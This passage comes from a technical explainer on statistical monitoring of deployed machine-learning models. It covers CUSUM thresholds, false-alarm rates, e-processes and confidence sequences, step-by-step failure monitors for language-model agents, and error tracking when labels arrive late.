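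Because of these fresh starts, the waiting time for a false alarm is close to exponential, and the chance of one within *n* days is approximately 1 − e^(−*n*/ARL). With an ARL of 931 days, the chance within a year is 1 − e^(−365/931), or 32%. The ARL is longer than a typical wait because a few very long runs raise the average, and half of all waits end before day 645.

The table applies this formula to several thresholds. The ARLs are SAS's, except for the last row, which comes from a standard approximation.

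| Threshold *h* | ARL | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Average days to detect a fall of 2.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard errors | 335 days | 66% | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 32% | 10.4 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 13% | 12.4 |
| 7 | about 7,000 | 5% | 14.4 |

A team monitoring one model needs a threshold of seven standard errors to keep the chance of a false alarm in a year to at most 5%, and it detects a real change four days later than it would at five. That trade-off seems worthwhile for most uses. A dashboard of 16 models would raise about six false alarms a year at five standard errors. Keeping its chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% takes a threshold of nearly ten, and detection then takes about 20 days.

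To cap the probability of a false alarm for all time, the threshold has to keep rising. The simplest example is the rule that looks at each day's score alone. The team can allow a false-alarm probability of α/(*t*(*t* + 1)) on day *t*. These amounts add up to α over an infinite number of days, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. With α at 5%, the line is 2 standard errors below the baseline on day 1, 3.3 on day 10 and about 5 after a year. If the line stayed constant, the daily chances would add up without limit.

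Yu, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2020), in *A Note on Online Change Point Detection*, prove both kinds of guarantee for a version of CUSUM that does not need a known baseline. On day *t* it splits the record after every earlier day *s* and computes

*D* = √(*s*(*t* − *s*)/*t*) × |average up to day *s* − average after day *s*|

The detector raises an alarm if any of its test statistics passes a threshold. If the average time to a false alarm (the average run length, or ARL) must be at least γ days, the threshold is the same every day, and a larger γ raises it only in proportion to √log(γ). If the probability of ever raising a false alarm must instead be at most α, the threshold on day *t* is proportional to √log(*t*/α), so it rises over time. With the ARL guarantee, the detection delay is of order log(γ), whenever the change comes. With the cap on false-alarm probability, the delay is of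 order log(*d*/α), where *d* is the number of days before the change, so later changes take somewhat longer to detect.

The cap also means that the test may never detect a change that it does not detect fairly soon. If a change comes after *s* days, *D* cannot grow much beyond √*s* times the size of the change, measured in standard errors, however long the team waits, because the record before the change gets no longer. The threshold, meanwhile, keeps rising. Yu and colleagues confirm that the test is most powerful just after the change, and show that it will probably never raise an alarm if there is too little data before the change.

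The threshold in their proof is also far too high for practical use. For normal scores and an α of 5%, it is about 14 standard errors on day 365, while a 3-point fall after 100 days could not raise *D* much above 10.6. The authors say they did not try to make the constants small, and recommend setting thresholds by simulation. E-processes, covered in the next section, use Ville's inequality to provide a cap that is often tighter.

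Yu and colleagues also analyse a compromise that caps the probability of a false alarm within any window of a fixed length. This is probably the most useful guarantee for most teams, because "at most a 5% chance in any year" is easier to plan around than an ARL of 7,000 days. False alarms can still accumulate over the years.

### Setting the threshold by simulation

If the assumptions behind the tabulated ARLs are doubtful, the team can calibrate the threshold on its own data. Suppose it has 100 days of scores from before any change and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the next year.

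1. Draw 465 scores at random from the 100, putting each one back after drawing it. This resampling of real data is called the bootstrap.
2. Treat the first 100 draws as an artificial baseline period and estimate the mean and spread from them.
3. Run CUSUM on the other 365, exactly as it would run live, and record the highest value the sum reaches.
4. Repeat the first three steps 10,000 times.
5. Set *h* at the level that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.

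With 10,000 repeats, the random error in the 5% false-alarm rate is about 0.2 percentage points. To set the threshold by average run length (ARL) instead, the team runs each artificial series until the sum crosses a trial threshold, averages the waiting times, and adjusts the threshold until the average is long enough. The team can also generate the scores from a formula. For 200 fresh items with a pass rate of 80%, the binomial distribution reproduces the longer lower tail that the normal curve misses.

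Step 2 is easy to leave out. If every artificial series uses the true mean of the data it came from, the calibration does not account for the error in the baseline.

The result depends on the 100 days being free of changes. If they include an undetected bad week, the artificial years will contain bad weeks too, and the threshold will be too high. The 100 days also have to be typical of the year to come, because a record from a quiet summer is a poor guide to the noise in a busy autumn. The 5% false-alarm probability applies to one year. Using the same threshold for five years would raise it to roughly 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

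Drawing single days at random also removes any correlation between neighbouring days, so the threshold doesn't account for it. The usual remedy is to draw blocks of consecutive days, long enough to contain most of the correlation.

In *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg and Mannor (2021) monitor the rewards of agents that have finished training and now repeat a task, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 1,000 steps in the cheetah task, and rewards hundreds of steps apart are still correlated. Episodes are independent of one another, so Greenberg and Mannor use them as natural blocks, resampling whole episodes and keeping the order of steps within each one.

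Their procedure tests the latest rewards 40 times per episode for 50 episodes, each time over both the last 5 and the last 50 episodes. That makes 4,000 heavily overlapping tests. A Bonferroni correction would set the level for each test at about 0.001%. Instead, they simulate many 50-episode runs from a reference set of 10,000 episodes, record the smallest p-value in each run, and set the threshold at the value that 5% of these minima fall below. The calibration took about half an hour on one processor core for each task and test statistic.

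On new episodes from an unchanged environment, the false-alarm rates were close to 5% for every test in all three tasks. Each rate comes from 100 runs, so the random error is about two percentage points, and a true rate of 3% or 8% could give a similar result. This is enough to show that the method works despite strong correlation within episodes. The method also assumes that there is no correlation between episodes, and these runs do not test what happens when there is. For a language-model service, where consecutive days are often correlated, episodes of a week or more would be safer than single days.

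Calibrating tests to the same false-alarm rate also makes comparisons between them fair. In a pendulum task, Greenberg and Mannor increased the penalty for the agent's movements. Their test, which gives less weight to the noisiest steps of an episode, detected the change in every run, usually within a few episodes. A test on the plain average reward did not detect it even when the penalty had tripled.

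### Thresholds that do not need a sample of normal data

Some tests don't require us to know what normal scores look like. Ackerman and colleagues use change point models, which split the record at every possible date, compare the scores before and after each split with a standard two-sample test, and take the largest difference. If the two-sample test uses only the ranks of the scores, its behaviour on unchanged, independent data doesn't depend on their distribution, so statisticians can simulate the thresholds once and reuse them for any distribution.

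The thresholds also rise with time here, but for a different reason than in Yu and colleagues' work. A longer record has more possible split dates, so the largest difference tends to be bigger. The rising threshold offsets this and keeps the chance of a false alarm at each new observation constant, given no alarm so far. The average run length (ARL) to a false alarm is then the inverse of that chance, but the probability of ever raising a false alarm is not capped.

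One experiment tested the method on a classifier of handwritten digits trained without one of the ten digits. It monitored the classifier's confidence in its answers, which requires no correct labels. Each series had 1,000 images of the other nine digits, followed by 1,000 in which the unseen digit appeared at various rates. The rank-based version (Cramér–von Mises) raised a false alarm in the first half of about 5% of series. A version based on Student's *t*-test did so in about 10%, probably because its thresholds assume normally distributed data and confidence scores are far from normal. Two methods that repeated an ordinary *t*-test without correcting for the repetition did much worse, and one almost always raised a false alarm before the unseen digit appeared.

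Ackerman and colleagues describe their setting as a 5% chance of a false alarm at each observation, which taken literally would mean an average of one every 20 observations. A rate of 5% over 1,000 observations corresponds to an average run length (ARL) of about 20,000, so the thresholds they used must have been much stricter than that. Even those thresholds would produce a false alarm in about 40% of series of 10,000 normal images. A service that handles thousands of requests an hour would reach 10,000 within a day, so reports should state the length of the series with any false-alarm rate.

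### Ignoring changes too small to matter

With enough data, a well-calibrated monitor detects changes too small to matter. If the team tested 20,000 items a day instead of 200, the standard error would be 0.28 points, and CUSUM would detect a fall from 80% to 79.7% in about ten days. The alarm would be correct, but retraining the model would cost more than the fall itself would.

Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, proposes raising an alarm only when performance has moved away from the baseline by more than a tolerated amount. In place of "no change", the hypothesis under test becomes

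|current quality − baseline| ≤ tolerance

Armitage describes a similar device for clinical trials, an "indifference zone" around zero that lets a trial continue even when the data rule out a difference of exactly zero.

Heinrichs estimates current quality by fitting a smooth curve to the scores. The alarm sounds when the curve's distance from the baseline exceeds the tolerance plus a margin for noise. He computes that margin in two ways, from the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random deviations, and from simulated noise. He compares both versions with four kinds of alternative:

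- a naive rule that compares each single score with the baseline, with no margin for noise
- a *t*-test on the average of the latest scores, repeated at the 5% level
- the same *t*-test with a Bonferroni correction
- two forms of CUSUM, which work only with zero tolerance

The simplest experiment simulates a model whose quality stays at 90%, with random noise of 5 points in each score. The first 40 scores provide the baseline and the next 160 are monitored. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs with a false alarm. In the correlated case, the noise in neighbouring scores has a correlation of 0.4.

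| Scheme | Independent noise, no tolerance | Correlated noise, no tolerance | Independent noise, 1-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *t*-test, uncorrected | 81% | 96% | 30% |
| *t*-test, Bonferroni | 15% | 45% | 1.5% |
| Smooth curve, Gumbel margin | 5% | 21% | 3% |
| Smooth curve, simulated margin | 29% | 59% | 5% |
| CUSUM (both forms) | 3.5% | 12% | not applicable |

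The uncorrected *t*-test fails badly, as expected from the repeated-looks table. (A rolling *z*-test on judge scores, described in a later section, did about as badly, with a false-alarm rate of 75%.) The 15% rate for the Bonferroni version is more surprising, since that correction is supposed to be too strict. The cause seems to be the error in the baseline. The *t*-test compares the average of 40 recent scores with the average of 40 baseline scores, but its formula accounts for the error in only one of them. The true standard error is about 1.4 times as large as the formula gives, and correcting for repeated looks cannot fix this.

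The simulated margin probably goes wrong in a similar way, because the simulation leaves out the error in the baseline. The margin's false-alarm rate was still 21% with 200 baseline scores instead of 40. Correlated noise more than triples CUSUM's false alarms, because this version measures the spread of single scores and ignores the correlation. Heinrichs's own schemes estimate the correlation, but they need plenty of data to do it well. The Gumbel version's false-alarm rate fell from 21% to 7% with 200 baseline scores.

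Heinrichs concludes that CUSUM is the best choice when any change matters and that the Gumbel version is the most reliable when some change is tolerated. But the Gumbel version's advantage depends on the shape of the decline. When quality fell smoothly by 20 points and the tolerance was 18 points, the Bonferroni *t*-test raised an alarm in 48% of runs and the Gumbel version in 21%. After a sudden 20-point drop, the figures were 75% and 42%. When the decline was irregular, with short dips that a 40-score average smooths out, and the tolerance was 10 points, the Gumbel version raised an alarm in 43% of runs and the *t*-test in 1%.

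Another set of experiments, labelled "real data" in the paper, used small classifiers trained on artificial data drawn from two normal distributions. For a logistic regression with a steady accuracy of about 95%, the uncorrected *t*-test raised a false alarm in every run when the tolerance was zero and in none when it was one percentage point. Each average in this test covers 10,000 answers, so one percentage point is more than four standard errors. A tolerance therefore protects best against false alarms when data are plentiful, which is also when trivial changes would otherwise cause the most alarms.

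In the running example, CUSUM still raises an alarm after 142 days on average when the fall is only half of the allowance *k*, so *k* is not a tolerance. To tolerate a fall of one point, the team can lower the baseline from 80% to 79% and leave *k* and *h* unchanged. The ARL is then about 931 days for a model at 79% and much longer for one still at 80%. The fall to 77% now counts as only two points, so CUSUM takes about 19 days to detect it instead of 9.

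## Tests that stay valid at every look

The corrections in the previous section depend on a schedule of looks, a fixed period or a stock of normal scores to simulate from. Anytime-valid tests need none of these. The team can look after every item and stop or continue for any reason, and the error guarantee still holds. Xie considers such tests well suited to deployed language models, because people query the models repeatedly and use their outputs selectively.

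### Betting against "no change"

Imagine a casino that takes bets on the next test item, at odds that are fair if the pass rate is still 80%. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on failure. Each item multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(0.80 − *x*)

where *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the size of the bet. With λ = 0.1875, a failure multiplies the team's wealth by 1.15 and a pass multiplies it by 0.9625. For an unchanged model the average factor is 0.8 × 0.9625 + 0.2 × 1.15 = 1, so the team cannot expect to gain. If the pass rate has fallen to 77%, the average factor is 1.0056. A team that turns 1 into 20 has either been very lucky or been betting at the wrong odds, so its wealth measures the evidence against "no change". Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace this way of testing back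 to Jean Ville in 1939.

These two factors are the likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses for single items, so the logarithm of the team's wealth is CUSUM's running sum without the reset. On average, it loses 0.52 a day before the fall and gains 0.54 a day after it.

After the fall, wealth grows fastest in the long run at λ = 0.1875. Larger bets raise the average factor, 1 + 0.03λ, but wealth multiplies from item to item, so its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factor, which declines beyond that point. Doubling the bet cuts the growth from 0.54 a day to 0.06. At λ = 5, a single correct answer reduces the team's wealth to zero, and no later evidence can raise it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm".

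The best λ depends on the new pass rate, which the team does not know. It can choose each bet from the scores so far, for example by treating their average as the new pass rate. Or it can split its initial wealth among many values of λ and add up the results, which is the method of mixtures. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use a mixture with a simple formula. For roughly normal daily scores, with bets suited to shifts of about one daily standard error in either direction, the wealth after *n* days is

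(1/√(*n* + 1)) × exp(*n* *z*² / (2(*n* + 1)))

where *z* is the distance of the running average from the baseline, in standard errors of that average. If the average is exactly 80% after 100 days, the team still has about a tenth of its money.

### Ville's inequality

Ville proved that if nothing has changed, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α:

P(wealth ≥ 1/α at any time) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the team raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. The probability of a false alarm is then at most 5% over the whole test, however often the team looks.

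To prove this, suppose the team stops when its wealth reaches 1/α, or on day *n* if that comes first. Every bet was fair, so its average wealth when it stops is still 1. Wealth is never negative, so the runs that reached 1/α contribute at least 1/α times their probability to that average. The probability of reaching 1/α by day *n* is therefore at most α. This bound holds for every *n*, so it also holds if monitoring never ends.

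The bound is fairly tight. Ramdas and colleagues attribute most of the slack to overshoot, because wealth usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. In the running example, a team that checks its wealth once a day has a false-alarm probability of about 3%, compared with the bound of 5%. If it checks after every item, the jumps are smaller and the probability is close to 5%.

An e-process is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if nothing has changed, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time. Ville's inequality holds for every e-process. The team's wealth is an e-process for a pass rate of 80%, and also for any higher rate, since a bet on failure then loses money on average. When one game cannot cover every version of "no change", the team can play a separate game against each version and use the lowest wealth across the games, which is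 also an e-process.

### Confidence sequences

Betting can also produce intervals. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set up one game for every possible mean, with odds that are fair if that mean is the true one. A candidate mean drops out when the wealth in its game reaches 20 times its starting value. The means that remain at each time form an interval, and the series of intervals is called a 95% confidence sequence. With a probability of at least 95%, every interval in the series contains the true mean. This is because the true mean drops out only if wealth grows 20-fold at fair odds, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of that to 5%.

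Ordinary 95% intervals do not provide this guarantee. If the team computes one every day for an unchanged model, the repeated-looks figures in the previous section imply a 37% chance that at least one of the first 100 will miss the true pass rate. Intervals with the stronger guarantee are wider. With the mixture above, the interval extends 3.0 standard errors either side of the average on day 10, 3.3 on day 100 and 3.5 after a year, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. On day 10 that is ±2.7 points instead of ±1.8. Allowing unlimited looks adds surprisingly little width, since Pocock's limit for ten planned looks was already 2.6 standard errors.

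These intervals assume that the mean stays constant. They suit a team that has just updated its model and wants to estimate the new pass rate and be able to stop testing once the interval is narrow enough. If the pass rate changes during the test, the interval is not valid for the rate before or after the change.

### The cost of a late change

A single game has the same weakness when the change comes late. If the bet of λ = 0.1875 starts on the day the pass rate falls, log wealth grows by 0.54 a day and reaches the required log 20, or 3.0, in about six days. If the bet started 100 days earlier, log wealth is about −52 when the pass rate falls, and reaching 3.0 at the same rate takes about 102 days.

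The next table compares this with other ways of betting. It uses average growth and ignores noise.

| Bet | Days to reach 20, if the game began on the day of the fall | If it began 100 days before | If it began 1,000 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 0.1875 | 6 | 102 | 972 |
| Fixed, half that size | 7 | 40 | 337 |
| Mixture of bet sizes | 8 | 37 | 114 |
| Sized each day from the last 20 days' average | 13 | 18 | 60 |

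Halving the bet keeps three quarters of the growth after the fall and loses money only a quarter as fast before it. Adaptive bets do better because they stay small while scores are near 80%. The mixture loses hardly any money in the quiet period, but its wealth depends on the average of the whole record, so 1,000 good days dilute the fall. Bets based on the last 20 days respond to the fall sooner, but they also respond to noise while the model is healthy. This loses about 0.025 of log wealth a day, or 25 over 1,000 days. With all of these methods, a later change takes longer to detect.

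### Restarting the game

CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting its sum at zero, and the equivalent for betting is to start new games. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop two versions. Let *e*ₜ be the factor for day *t*, here the product of that day's 200 item factors. The versions are

*M*ₜ = max(*M*ₜ₋₁, 1) × *e*ₜ

*M*ₜ = (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1) × *e*ₜ

and both start from *M*₀ = 0. The first keeps the wealth of the most successful game among those begun on each day so far. Its logarithm follows the CUSUM recursion. The second adds up the wealth of all the games, as Shiryaev–Roberts does. If the team raises an alarm when *M*ₜ reaches 1/α, the ARL is at least 1/α days.

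Shin and colleagues explain the guarantee with a betting analogy. Each day the team receives one dollar and starts a new game with it, while all the earlier games continue. If nothing has changed, every game is fair, so the average total in dollars at the time of an alarm equals the average number of days until the alarm. The total at an alarm is at least 1/α dollars, so the average number of days must also be at least 1/α. The first version's value never exceeds this total, so the guarantee covers it as well.

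The threshold for an ARL of 931 days is 931, so no simulation or table is needed. Saha and Ramdas note that the definition of an e-detector also limits false alarms over shorter periods. With a threshold of *A*, the probability of a false alarm within *m* days is at most *m*/*A*. A team that wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year can therefore use a threshold of 365/0.05 = 7,300.

Restarting normally removes the lifetime cap on false alarms. Shin and colleagues show how to keep it by giving each new game a smaller initial stake, so that the stakes never total more than 1. If the game begun on day *t* receives 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)), the alarm threshold can stay at 20. A fall after 100 days then takes about 23 days to detect, and a fall after 1,000 days takes about 31, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the date of the change. After a year, this test requires evidence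 equivalent to roughly 5.4 standard errors, compared with about 14 for Yu and colleagues' test, which also works without a known baseline.

### Comparison with CUSUM

For daily bets with λ = 0.1875, the max version is CUSUM in another notation, so the only drawback of the general guarantee is a higher threshold. The table compares the detectors for the fall to 77%. The e-detector figures come from standard approximations for normal scores.

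| Detector | Required ARL | Actual ARL | Days to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold from SAS's table | 931 days | 931 | 9 |
| E-detector, sum of games | 931 days | about 1,700 | 11 |
| E-detector, best game | 931 days | about 6,000 | 13 |

The two e-detectors are slower because they raise false alarms less often than the team allowed. False alarms are much rarer with the best-game version, as a trivial case from Shin and colleagues shows. If the team never bets, every *e*ₜ equals 1. The sum of games still grows by one dollar a day and reaches the threshold on day 1/α, while the best game stays at one dollar forever. At the same threshold, the sum always raises the alarm at least as early as the best game, so Shin and colleagues recommend the sum unless the team knows enough about normal scores to compute a lower threshold for the best game.

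Shin and colleagues also compared the two methods on eight seasons of winning margins for the Cleveland Cavaliers, the basketball team LeBron James rejoined in 2014. With the threshold at 1,000 games, the sum of games detected an improvement in March 2015, and the best game detected it in February 2016.

The gap between the two delays widens when the team updates its detector after every item. An ARL of 931 days is then 186,200 items, and the threshold rises to match. The best-game version takes about 21 days to detect the fall, while the sum still takes about 11 because updating after every item also adds 200 new dollars to it each day.

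In a simulation, Shin and colleagues compared their detectors with a CUSUM that was given the exact new success rate. The rate rose from 50% to 60%, and the target ARL was 500 observations. The e-detectors were given only a range for the new rate, 51% to 99%, so they mixed many bet sizes. The CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, averaging 91 observations, and a GLR test had the longest of the four, at 124. The sum of games, using the theorem's threshold of 500, fell between them. When the change came late, the sum of games was faster than CUSUM, presumably because the older games had already accumulated some money by chance. This does not contradict CUSUM's optimality, which concerns the worst case.

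GLR uses the shift size that best fits the data already seen. Shin and colleagues warn that this does not in general produce an e-detector, so the GLR threshold has to be set by simulation. A mixture over shift sizes keeps the false-alarm guarantee because its weights are fixed in advance.

For very long ARLs, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, work out the unavoidable cost of assuming little about the scores. Suppose a detector must have an ARL of at least γ for every distribution that counts as "no change". They prove that its delay, relative to log γ, cannot in the limit be shorter than

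1 / (smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and any unchanged one)

The proof divides time into blocks slightly shorter than this delay. A long ARL means that in at least one block, a false alarm is very unlikely if none has come before. If the change happens at the start of that block, the data in it almost never contain enough evidence to justify an alarm. For scores between 0 and 1 with a change in the mean, Ram and Ramdas build a betting detector that reaches the bound.

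With pass/fail items, this means no loss in the limit, because the unchanged model hardest to distinguish from one at 77% is one at exactly 80%, which is also what CUSUM assumes. With graded scores, the loss can be large. Suppose a judge gives each answer 0, ½ or 1, and the shares of the three grades change from 10%, 20% and 70% to 20%, 6% and 74%. The mean falls from 0.80 to 0.77. A CUSUM designed for both distributions would gain nearly 40 times as much information from each answer as any test that has to allow for every distribution with a mean of 0.80, because it can use the sharp fall in half marks. A team that knows both distributions should use them, but few teams have that knowledge.

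### What the guarantee rests on

The scores need known limits. The factor 1 + λ(0.80 − *x*) stays positive for every score from 0 to 1 as long as λ is below 5, so the same bets work for a judge's graded scores. If those scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for pass/fail items, a bet of about λ = 2.75 yields roughly 15 times as much evidence per item from a 3-point fall. But a reward-model score with no upper limit could make wealth negative, which breaks the proof. The team would have to cap such scores or assume something about their tails.

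The baseline has to be right, as it does for CUSUM. Suppose the team estimates it at 80% but the true rate has always been 79.3%. The average daily factor is then about 1.3 instead of 1, so the games are no longer fair. With the threshold at 931, the best-game version would raise a false alarm about every 460 days. The team can protect itself by betting against a slightly lower baseline, but real drops would then take somewhat longer to detect.

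The guarantee holds even when scores are dependent, provided that, whatever the scores so far, the expected pass rate of an unchanged model on the next item is at least 80%. Correlation between days can violate this condition. If a bad day is usually followed by another for reasons unrelated to the model, the expected score after a bad day is below 80% and the next bet is in the team's favour. Autocorrelation is therefore a problem for anytime-valid tests, as it is for CUSUM, unless the team sets the baseline low enough to cover its ordinary bad spells. Re-using a fixed set of items is less of a problem. If the answers are independent and the average chance of success is 80%, differences in difficulty can only lower the expected daily factor, which makes the test more cautious.

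Finally, the team must fix each bet before it sees the score. If it could choose between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1875 afterwards, it would gain 15% on every failure and lose nothing on any pass. Its wealth would typically reach 20 after about 107 items even if the model had not changed. Re-running a bad batch or switching judges after seeing the day's results has a similar effect. The team may change λ overnight, using all the scores so far.

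Saha and Ramdas offer a method for teams that have no baseline. They run the sum of games separately for every possible baseline and use the smallest total, so the detector raises an alarm only when no constant distribution fits the data well. This version detects both rises and falls. It needs a reasonably long record before the change, because a model that was already at 77% on the first day looks the same as an unchanged model with a 77% pass rate. With enough history, the delay is about log(*A*) divided by the information per observation, as it is when the baseline is known. A lifetime cap on false alarms adds a term to the delay that grows with the logarithm of the change date. Under this cap, as under Yu and colleagues' cap, the detector may never react to a given change, so Saha and Ramdas state its delay as a bound that holds with high probability instead of as an average.

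Later sections apply e-processes to the error rates of deployed models and to drift in a judge.

### Bets within a single agent run

An e-process can also follow one task from start to finish. E-valuator, which Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, designed for language-model agents, decides during a run whether the agent is likely to fail. An agent works in steps, such as writing code or calling a tool, and a verifier model scores each step. These runs vary in length, and a check after every step is another case of repeated looks. "No change" becomes "this run will succeed", and the evidence after step *t* is

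*M*ₜ = *p*(scores so far, given failure) / *p*(scores so far, given success)

If both distributions were known, this ratio would be an e-process, and a threshold of 1/α would limit false alarms among successful runs to α. Sadhuka and colleagues instead estimate the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step, using past runs with known outcomes, to predict success from the scores up to that point. The estimated ratio may not be an e-process, so they calibrate the threshold on a separate set of successful runs. They record the highest value that *M* reaches in each run and choose a threshold that, with probability 1 − δ, at most a share α of future successful runs will cross. With α and δ both at 5%, calibration requires at least 59 successful runs, and with fewer the method never raises an alarm.

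Sadhuka and colleagues report that their method controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than the other methods they tried, including the verifier's raw scores, across six datasets and three agents. On one dataset, stopping runs that seemed likely to fail kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, question whether monitoring needs such complex methods. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed cutoff calibrated on past runs. They compare two ways of setting that cutoff with two versions of E-valuator, one using the anytime-valid threshold and the other the calibrated one. On step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, the anytime-valid version exceeded its false-alarm limit at the 5% and 10% settings for Mistral-7B, a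 small model that solved only 26% of the problems. Every other monitor stayed within its limits. This does not contradict Ville's inequality, which applies to the true ratio and not to an estimate. The estimate may well have been poor with so few correct solutions.

The simple line and the calibrated E-valuator caught similar shares of the failures on these problems, but the simple line raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. The delays are hard to compare because Schirmer and colleagues average them only over the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late will look slower. Across two sets of harmful conversations, the calibrated E-valuator found the most failures in one and the simple line found the most in the other.

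The difference is small, probably because the verifier reads the whole run so far before giving each score. Its latest score already summarises the earlier steps, so accumulating the scores adds little. Daily benchmark results are different because each day's score covers only that day's items.

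## Watching a deployed model when correct answers arrive late or never

The tests described so far need a score for every item. A team can score a model on a benchmark because it has the correct answers, called labels, in advance, but in real use it often has none. A bank finds out that a payment was fraudulent when the customer complains weeks later, and a hospital may never find out whether a patient it treated would otherwise have fallen ill. How well a team can monitor a deployed model depends mostly on how many labels it gets and how soon.

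Labels also let a team tell harmful changes from harmless ones by tracking a deployed model's errors instead of its inputs. The inputs change constantly, and many of these changes don't affect the model's accuracy. Without labels, the team sees only the inputs and the model's outputs, so it has to assume something about how these relate to errors.

### Prompt labels

Suppose people check 200 of a model's real answers every day and report the results that evening. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose raising an alarm when

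*L*ₜ > *U* + tolerance

*U* is an upper confidence bound on the model's error rate before deployment, and *L*ₜ is a lower confidence bound on its average error rate from deployment to day *t*. *L*ₜ comes from a confidence sequence, so its guarantee covers every day at once. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, because a false alarm requires at least one bound to be wrong.

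The method requires independent items and an error measure with known bounds, but it assumes nothing about how the inputs change. The error rate may also drift from day to day. The betting intervals in the previous section require a constant mean, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence for the running average.

They tested the method on artificially distorted handwritten digits, using a small network trained on clean ones. They tolerated a 10% rise in errors. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful. This is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye, so someone inspecting the inputs would probably have worried about the wrong ones. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog consistently pushed performance past the tolerance.

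Averaging over the whole period since deployment makes the method slow. Suppose the team measured an error rate of 20% on 20,000 items before deployment and tolerates a rise of one percentage point. *U* is then about 20.6% and the alarm line about 21.6%. By a rough calculation with normal scores, a model whose error rate is 23% from the first day triggers an alarm after about six weeks. If the rate rises to 23% after 100 good days, those days hold the average down and the alarm takes nearly eight months. CUSUM with the same tolerance takes about 19 days.

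Podkopaev and Ramdas mention starting a new test at every time point, the remedy that the previous section applied to betting games. This replaces the lifetime cap on false alarms with a guaranteed ARL. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats the problem as change detection, and its method detects larger rises in the model's loss sooner.

### A few labels and a cheap score for everything

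Checking 200 answers a day costs money, while a judge can score thousands cheaply. But the judge makes mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the cheap scores on every item and correct them with labels on a sample. For each day's error rate they compute

estimate = η × *J* + (*Y* − η × *J*′)

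*J* is the share of unchecked answers that the judge marks wrong. *Y* is the share of checked answers that people mark wrong, and *J*′ is the share of those same answers that the judge marks wrong. η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge marks 15% of a day's 3,000 unchecked answers wrong. People check another 200 from that day and find 46 errors, or 23%. The judge marks 34 of the same 200 wrong, or 17%. With η = 1, the estimate is 15% + 23% − 17% = 21%. The correction adds six points to the judge's 15% because the judge missed some errors in the checked sample. The estimate is still two points below the human figure of 23% because the judge marked a larger share of answers wrong in the checked sample than in the unchecked one.

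The standard error of the human figure alone is 3.0 points. If people and the judge agree on 180 of the 200 answers, combining them lowers it to 2.3 points, about what 340 human labels would give. A judge that guessed at random would add noise, so Zhang and colleagues choose η from past data, which gives a useless judge a value near zero. Here the best value is about 0.74, which lowers the standard error to 2.2 points. The team must fix η before it sees the day's data, for the same reason that a bettor must place a bet before seeing the outcome.

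The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, so putting a confidence sequence around its running average gives the same kind of false-alarm guarantee as before. Because the correction uses each day's labels, the guarantee also holds if the judge changes. It does require people to check a random sample of the answers. If they check only the conversations that drew complaints, the correction measures the judge's bias on complaints and may be wrong for other conversations.

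Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model answering multiple-choice and similar questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200 they introduced questions that a larger model had answered incorrectly. The average error rate since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. With only the labelled questions, the alarm came at about step 530. The table gives the average alarm step when another model supplied labels for the unlabelled questions.

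| Source of cheap labels | η fixed at 1 | η chosen from past data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best combination cuts the delay, counted from step 280, from about 250 steps to 170. The weakest labeller with η fixed at 1 shortens it by almost nothing. The reductions are useful but fairly modest, and the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than most teams would accept.

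### Late labels

If labels arrive 30 days late, the team can run the same tests on 30-day-old answers. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but every alarm comes 30 days later. The team has to wait until all the labels for a given day have arrived, because the earliest ones contain too much fraud. A customer may report a fraudulent payment within a week, but the bank can count a payment as genuine only after a long time without a complaint.

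Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for correct answers the blind period and asks what indirect signals can show during it. One signal is the model's confidence. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the items where its confidence is 80%, its average confidence estimates its accuracy. But a change that makes the model wrong more often may not lower its confidence, so the estimate typically stays too high after such a change, when the team needs it.

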